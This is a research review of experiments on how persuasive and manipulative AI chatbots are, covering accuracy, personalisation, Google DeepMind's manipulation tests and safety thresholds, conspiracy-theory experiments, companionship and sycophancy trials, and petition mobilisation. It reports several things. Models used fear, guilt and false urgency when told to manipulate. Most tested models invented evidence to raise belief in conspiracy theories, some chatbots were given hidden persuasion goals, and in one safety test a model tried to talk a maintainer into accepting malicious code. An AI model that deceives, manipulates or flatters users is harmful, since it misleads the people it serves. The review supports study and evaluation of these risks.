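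The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal information. Such a system would move opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average persuasive conversation.

A developer can make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion. However, someone who selects only for persuasion has no reason to keep the model accurate.

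### Does falsehood itself persuade?

For ordinary political issues, the evidence suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims and did not themselves help to persuade people. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

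People don't seem to penalise false claims much either. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

Lying adds more to a model's persuasiveness when the position it argues for is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a model to argue for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. In a separate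 experiment, they told it to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6.

Instructing a model to be accurate weakens its arguments for false beliefs much more than its arguments for debatable policies. Plenty of true facts support either side of the minimum wage debate, so making up false ones adds little, but few support the claim that the government controls people with chemicals from aircraft. The instruction would do little against a campaign that selects only the true facts that suit it.

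### Personalised messages

In the *Science* study, using personal information about participants made the model only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. It added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and none of the three methods tested added more than 1 point. In the first method, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. In the other two, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the model or choose its replies.

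Argyle and colleagues had already found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each person's view on immigration or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Messages tailored to the person's background and beliefs worked about as well as generic ones, and both moved opinion by a few points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points and would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points, so the two studies are consistent.

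An experiment by Salvi and colleagues in 2025 seems to contradict them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this increase would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. But according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the experiment compared GPT-4, given personal information, with human debaters. The 81.2% therefore combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of personalisation. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same model with and without the information, as Hackenburg and Argyle did.

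Other studies have found inconsistent benefits from personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Personalisation can therefore backfire if the persuader's information is wrong, which may reduce its average benefit.

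Personal information may also add little because people reveal the most useful part of it during the conversation. Someone who says that a basic income would be unfair to people who work has told the model which objection to answer, and knowing their age or party helps little beyond that. Another possibility, which Hackenburg and colleagues favour, is that the same arguments tend to work on most people, so tailoring them to each person gains little.

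These experiments mostly used demographic details, political views and a short statement of opinion. They didn't test what a model could do with months of private conversations, in which someone may have revealed their debts, their fears or whom they trust. Argyle and colleagues caution that information that is harder to obtain might have a larger effect. There is good evidence that ordinary political targeting adds little to a capable model's persuasiveness, but much less evidence about the effect of a companion app that knows its user well.

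### Who can obtain the capability

Any chatbot user can tell the model to rely on facts and evidence, and this alone provides much of the gain in persuasiveness. The improvement between the two versions of GPT-4o came from post-training that only OpenAI could do. A developer can make a model more persuasive for all its users at once, possibly without meaning to.

Reward modelling lies between these two. Many small open models can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor the conversations or close the user's account. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could make such a model highly persuasive.

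But in the experiment, a specially trained GPT-4o chose each of the small model's replies. The researchers had trained it through OpenAI's service, which the company can monitor or refuse to provide. Training the small model to imitate successful conversations, which would have built the skill into the model itself, had no detectable effect. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need to train an open model to choose the replies, which seems feasible, but the researchers didn't test this.

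They would also need the data. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people who rated their opinions before and after, and such conversations are much harder to obtain than a small model. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share the full set of transcripts from the later experiments, partly because transcripts that show how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasive models.

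## Do models manipulate as well as argue?

Language models use manipulative techniques when told to, and sometimes when only given a side to argue. In tests so far, these techniques have not reliably made them more influential. But several models that were free to invent evidence raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when arguing for them about as much as they lowered it when arguing against them.

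### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first read information cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal of moving them to one side but was instructed not to deceive them or make up information. The third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. Each conversation had at least five exchanges.

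In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to keep a real $1 bonus or stake it on their plan, which could double or halve it. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects or less well-known risks. They could then give up some of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

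The table shows how many people changed their opinion in the direction the cards or the model favoured. People "switched" if they began on the opposite side and crossed the middle of the scale. They "strengthened" their view if they began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
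|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The model was much more effective than the cards in finance and somewhat more effective in policy. In health, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards, and only at getting people to switch.

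*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from other users, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their view, compared with 17% in finance. The model told to manipulate strengthened more people's views in health than in finance, but its lead over the cards was smaller.

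The effects on behaviour were smaller. The share of people who signed the petition rose from 34% with the cards to 39% or 40% with the model, and the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 60% or 62%. The model had no clear effect on donations, on paying for a supplement trial, or on asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The finance result doesn't show that people obeyed the model, since they staked the bonus on whatever plan they had chosen. Staking it wasn't clearly a mistake either, because they could gain more than they could lose.

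Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on policy and health, but fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. However, their comparison combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards. It therefore shows that some populations change their minds or sign petitions more readily, but not that AI influences them more.

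### Whether more manipulation means more influence

To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, the researchers looked for eight techniques in its replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the person's sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

In the policy experiments, the model told to manipulate used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model without that instruction.

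The researchers also had the model talk to simulated users, played by another language model. When the model only had to help the user reach a decision, it used manipulative techniques in 1.9% of its replies. This rose to 22.3% when it had a side to argue, and to 64.5% when its instructions called for manipulation. A company that tells its chatbot to promote a product might get some manipulation without asking for it.

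These rates are approximate because a language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, it agreed with experts only slightly more than chance. The experts agreed with ordinary people even less, so part of the problem is that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as manipulation.

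In the policy experiments, the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other version, but it changed hardly any more minds, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the finance experiments, it strengthened the views of more people but did not clearly get more people to switch.

Health is the exception, where the instruction to manipulate raised the share who switched from 41% to 55%. But it may have done so simply by making the model a better conversational partner. Participants found the health model less engaging and more repetitive than the models in the other domains, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. People rated the version told to manipulate as more knowledgeable and helpful than the other health version. The researchers counted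 techniques only in the policy conversations, so the data can't show whether manipulation caused the increase.

Some techniques may make a model less persuasive. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and they were more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested many of them. The model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those techniques look less effective than they are.

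A developer therefore can't measure a model's influence by counting its manipulative replies. The count is still a useful measure of process harm.

### Developers' safety tests

Google added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025 (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). It tests new models against an alert threshold, set below the critical capability level as a safety buffer. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

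Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than information cards on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest improvement. The newer model used manipulative techniques more often than the older one. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

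According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model's strongest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading the cards used as the baseline, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model.

None of these documents gives the alert threshold for manipulation as a number. In its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind says alert thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches one, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level and decides how to respond. It may change the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

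Google has been more open about its cybersecurity tests. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cybersecurity alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind then reported that it failed all 13 challenges in a harder set. Outsiders can see the evidence for the conclusion even if they disagree with it. For manipulation, they can't tell how much room is left above 3.6. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on that model's release, also criticizes the lack of detail in its framework results.

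The choice of topic also matters. In the nine-experiment study, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio was 4.8, for strengthening people's views in finance. The highest in the policy experiments, which measured behaviour with petitions and donations as the earlier 610-person test had, was 2.1. The threshold is unpublished, so nobody outside Google can say whether 4.8 would have crossed it. Google has since released Gemini 4, so these figures may also understate what its current models can do.

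OpenAI ran its own tests before it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Its safety reports from late 2024 and early 2025 describe MakeMePay, a test in which a model played a con artist trying to get money from a second model. In another test, MakeMeSay, the model tried to trick its partner into saying a secret word. OpenAI also compared its models' arguments with people's posts on a Reddit forum for changing minds. Tests between models are cheap and cannot hurt anyone, but a simulated victim may not behave like a real one. In Google DeepMind's study, the same model used manipulative techniques about twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

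### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues test deception more directly, because the researchers explicitly allowed most of the models to invent evidence. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, a model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant had rated between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale of belief. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

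The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. Although these averages are similar, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants did not seem to notice the deception, since they rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

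The ordinary version of GPT-4o had a similar effect, and its safeguards did not reduce how often it complied. Both versions argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked them to.

The fourth experiment tested newer models with their normal safeguards. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False share of its supporting claims |
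|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and sometimes refused outright, so people believed the theory less after talking to it. A developer can therefore release a capable model that mostly won't do this, although the experiment doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training made the difference. The other three developers' safeguards did little to prevent it.

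Of the three models that cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most but told the fewest lies. Selected true statements can mislead people too. In the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate.

This also limits what a simple instruction to be truthful can achieve. When Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o such an instruction, it did not argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, often because accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. In the other conversations, it still had 64% of its usual effect. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave out the instruction, so it could protect people only if the developer built it into the model.

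Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after they talked to GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

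Such a correction would be hard to provide in real life. It came immediately, from a model that had the full transcript and the information that the first model had been instructed to mislead. Most people who believe a false claim don't find out they were deceived, and fact-checkers rarely see people's private conversations with chatbots.

Believing a theory also didn't make people much keener to spread it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory rose by no more than 9 percentage points with any model, and none of these increases was clearly more than chance. When the models argued against the theory, the proportion fell by 24 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say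 in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to publish the posts.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age and political views made no reliable difference. All the participants started out undecided, so the experiments don't show whether a model could persuade someone who firmly rejects a theory.

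### What paid volunteers can reveal

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk people out of their savings or out of taking medicine they need. Akbulut and colleagues write that they could not justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they measured small changes and used them as an indicator of larger risks. Participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars.

These conditions probably make the models look more effective in some ways. Participants had no experience of the invented funds and supplements, so they had no settled opinions to overcome. In the policy experiments, the researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't check whether the campaign group existed. Participants also had little at stake, which gave them less reason to be careful than someone investing their pension.

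Other conditions probably make the models look less effective. The conversations were short and by text, whereas a romance scam can last for months. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned people that some information might be inaccurate, which a fraudster would not do. Under their ethics rules, Google DeepMind's researchers could not instruct the model to be as aggressive towards real people as towards simulated users. They also did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where users may be lonely or unwell.

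The experiments may therefore overstate or understate the danger in high-stakes settings. They are more useful for comparisons under the same conditions, such as testing whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one or whether a safeguard works. They cannot directly measure the risk of severe harm, which Google DeepMind's threshold also requires. King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

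Costello and colleagues also could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because their debriefing corrected those beliefs within minutes.

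## Do the changes last, build up with use, or lead to action?

Most persuasion experiments end a few minutes after the conversation, when participants rate their opinion for the second time. For manipulation to do its harm slowly, the changes in opinion would have to last, add up over repeated conversations and eventually alter what people do.

### How much of the effect remains

Few researchers contact their participants again to check whether the effect lasted, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. Those who have done so report very different results for how much of it remained.

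In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about a political issue. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers asked everyone who had taken part in the policy experiments to rate their opinions again, and 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people did so, typically ten months after their conversation. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new chance to donate.

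In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed, and the researchers measured the belief again about ten days and two months later.

| Change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Practically all |
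| Policy opinions, after talking to GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Policy opinions, after talking to newer models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Policy opinions, after talking to human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, could be zero |
| Larger donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

In the ten-month follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. AI's remaining effect was about 14% of the original, but it could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original.

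Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. In the *Science* study, about 60% of the effect disappeared in the first month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would have remained after another ten months, far less than the later experiments found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, issues and participants, but it suggests that a small part of the change becomes fairly stable.

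Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect over time as human persuaders did. They had a reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster. People who change their minds without thinking an argument through tend to change back sooner, and the models' long, rapid messages left little time to weigh each claim.

The studies don't explain why the conspiracy result lasted so much better. It may be because people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate, which pulls their opinions back towards where they started, while few people regularly hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory they have given up. If so, the effects of a correction might last longer than those of a political argument. The result is weak evidence of how long a false belief would last after a model had argued someone into it.

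### Confidence in one's own views

People can also become more or less sure of a view without changing sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers told the model to strengthen or weaken each person's view, and a control group had a non-political conversation. The model reduced people's confidence in their views but did not increase it. The reduction was still present up to 21 days later.

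*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points and that 1,293 people completed both surveys.

This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots will harden political divisions by telling people what they already think. However, people who care about an issue may have started out so confident that they had little room to become more so. The conversations also had only three rounds, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

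Doubt can be useful to a persuader too. A propagandist may only want people to stop trusting what they know about a war or an election.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

A follow-up after one conversation can't show whether effects build up with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest randomised trial of repeated use. It recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

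The researchers varied how much the chatbot did to build a relationship with the user, such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had its own experiences, or showing interest in the person. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations while it was writing to make it warmer, or subtracted to make it colder. This gave them finer control than written instructions, and participants could not undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B: two warmer than usual, two colder, and one unchanged.

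People became more attached to the warmer versions even as they enjoyed them less. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Averaged over the month, people who talked to the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended than those who talked to the colder ones. At the end of the trial, they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting grew during the trial with every version, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

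About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. The warmer versions did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health.

Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 ordinary chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were warmer than the last. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unchanged Llama to the version that produced the most attachment.

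Participants who had talked to the warmer versions also scored 4.9 points higher on a measure of belief that AI is really conscious and has feelings. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation with the same set of models. A month later, the warmer versions had raised this belief by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing what people believe about AI in general takes repeated conversations.

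The timing of the question could also explain the difference. People in the four-week trial answered it at the end of their last session, but those who had a single conversation answered it a month later, when a similar effect might have faded. The researchers also didn't assign people at random to one conversation or twenty. And the warmer versions of the model expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, which gave participants direct, though misleading, evidence for this particular belief, of a kind that a model couldn't offer in an argument about taxes.

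Half of the participants in the trial discussed UK policies instead of personal subjects. The chatbot argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after each conversation. These ratings could show whether the twentieth conversation was more or less persuasive than the first, but the paper's main results cover attachment, enjoyment, health and beliefs about AI. Participants also chose their topics from a list of 25, so the chatbot may not have argued for the same policy throughout.

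### Five days of personal advice

A shorter trial at Google DeepMind also found that people came to rate a chatbot more highly as they used it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The results cover the 992 people who finished. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's model received no information about them.

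As the days went by, participants felt closer to the model, rated it as more competent and useful, revealed more about themselves, and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. They also found it more acceptable for people in general to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things.

Personalisation made little difference to most of these outcomes. It did not make people feel closer to the model, and it made them less willing to take advice on the first day, perhaps because people find it unsettling when an unfamiliar model already seems to know them. The model that remembered earlier conversations may have led people to reveal more personal details, although they didn't report sharing more.

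The daily increases are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. Everyone in the study talked to a model every day, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed without the conversations. About 10% of participants dropped out, and if they were the ones who liked the model least, the average among the rest would be too high.

This study found changes in trust, closeness and people's views about using chatbots. More trust might make later persuasion more effective, but the study didn't include any attempt to persuade people of anything else.

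### Agreeable models and slanted writing assistants

A model can also influence people by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Warmer models are often more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector before the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest.

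Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies of how sycophancy affects users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues studied longer use and found that it made people less satisfied with their contact with others.

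The first study shows a change in belief, but not one that built up over repeated use. The second followed people over time, but found changes in how they felt about other people rather than in what they believed about the world.

Cheng and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with GPT-4's failure to make people more confident in their political views. The difference in topic may explain this. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot has usually told it only their own side and may be unsure whether they behaved well, whereas most people have already heard their political views challenged and defended many times.

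Writing assistants can influence people without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side in the post, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted in the same direction.

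Participants' beliefs changed in this experiment, but each person wrote only one post, so it shows that the influence exists without showing whether it grows with use. The influence deserves attention because an assistant built into an email program or word processor could reach the same person many times a day, without that person choosing to discuss the subject with an AI.

### From opinions to actions

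Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether models can get people to act as well as change their minds. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. A model tried to persuade some participants to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average, and the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

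To sign the petition, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions and new persuasion strategies, so it is unclear which of these changes explains the larger effect. The effects were at least comparable to those of other methods in earlier experiments, including face-to-face canvassing.

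The models influenced other actions less consistently. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 8 pence on average from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's organisation when they could move it to another charity. In the second experiment, a similar choice between charities shifted by 6.1 points. The first experiment also included a tedious task in which people could raise money by clicking up to 100 times. The model increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, and the increase was no longer clearly more than chance when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

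Petition signing rose by only 5 or 6 points in Google DeepMind's policy experiments, perhaps because the comparison group saw one-sided information cards instead of having a neutral conversation.

### Why changing minds and prompting action differ

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the models or strategies that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

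These correlations alone don't prove that the two effects are unrelated. With so few data points, the true correlations could plausibly be between about −0.5 and 0.55 in the first experiment and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The results on information are more convincing, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the effects on signing were similar, at about 12 points with the information instruction and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the information strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign.

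Participants' own reports fit this pattern. In both experiments, attitudes moved most in the groups where people said they had learned the most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning did not predict signing.

The other strategies came from research on how to get people to act:

- stirring empathy or outrage
- helping the person plan exactly when and how to act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
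- asking for small commitments and then larger ones
- getting the person to imagine regretting that they did nothing
- explaining what one person's action can achieve

An eighth strategy let the model combine any of these, including facts about the issue. It worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Planning came next, at 21.2 points, and growing commitments raised signing by 20.6. A model using growing commitments might first get someone to agree that no child should go hungry, then that the government should do more about it, and finally to sign.

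Facts about the issue still raised signing by 16.2 points, about two thirds as much as the combined strategy. So information can lead people to act, though without the special advantage it has for changing opinions. A campaign could therefore get much of the effect by giving people facts, without appeals to outrage or regret, which come closer to manipulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference by who changed. The models changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need another argument against them and may only need a reason to spend two minutes on a form. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation.

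The increase of 19.7 points therefore does not measure how many people the models converted. Most studies of AI persuasion measure only opinions, so they would miss much of the effect on supporters. A developer who relies on them might also test for the wrong skill, since the model that changes the most minds may not be the one that gets the most people to act.

But signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. The experiments don't show whether a model could get people to do something more costly, such as refuse a vaccine or join a violent group. Weaker evidence suggests that people act on AI advice about important matters. *Tailored to you* cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a model's advice about their health, career or relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites a study by Landes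 and colleagues, which found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the model justified it badly.

An action can do harm even if the opinion behind it soon fades. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster cannot get it back by changing their mind the next week. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a case from the institute's own testing, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The attempt would have succeeded if the maintainer had made that one decision.

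### Whether small changes add up

Suppose a chatbot argues for the same policy once a month, each conversation moves the user's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change remains a month later. After the second conversation, the total change is 14 points: 4 left over from the first and 10 from the second. After the third, it is 15.6. The total never goes above about 16.7 points, because at that level about 10 points fade between conversations, which is as much as each new one adds.

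The result is quite different if part of every change is permanent. If each conversation left a lasting change of 1.4 points, in line with the 14% that remained in the longest follow-up, twelve conversations would add up to a change of almost 17 points, and further conversations would add more. We can't tell from the follow-up studies which case is closer to the truth, because they measured what remained after a single conversation on an issue, and none lasted long enough to show that any change is permanent.

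Both calculations also assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. It might work less well because the user has already heard the best arguments, or better because the user has come to trust the chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but people who used it often were harder to persuade. These are correlations, because the experiments did not vary trust or use.

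The best direct test would compare people who had many conversations with a chatbot arguing for the same position with people who had only one, measuring both groups the same length of time after their last conversation. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion came closest in length, but Velez and colleagues found that the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person. Researchers may learn more from *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults over four waves, which includes measures of persuasion after each session.

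So far, trials of repeated use have mainly shown that people become more attached to a chatbot, more trusting of it and more willing to confide in it. The idea that changes in political or other beliefs build up in the same way is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, because some of the effect of a single conversation can last for months. However, the same studies show that most of a change in political opinion disappears without further persuasion.

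## Do the effects survive in ordinary use?

To persuade someone, a message has to reach them, and they then have to accept it. The political scientist John Zaller described these two steps in 1992, and researchers now use them to judge how much AI persuasion matters outside experiments. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to have the conversation and almost everyone therefore receives the message.

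The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them. If a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points but only one person in 50 talks to it, the average shift is 0.2 points. Simon uses this kind of reasoning to argue that it may be hard to turn AI's persuasive ability into real influence.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

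Velez and colleagues tested both steps at once, in conditions closer to ordinary use than any survey experiment. They built a chatbot platform with the usual commercial features, such as web search, voice and file uploads. In summer 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one would suit them from the start.

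For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or checking political claims. Trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income.
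- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income in the final survey.

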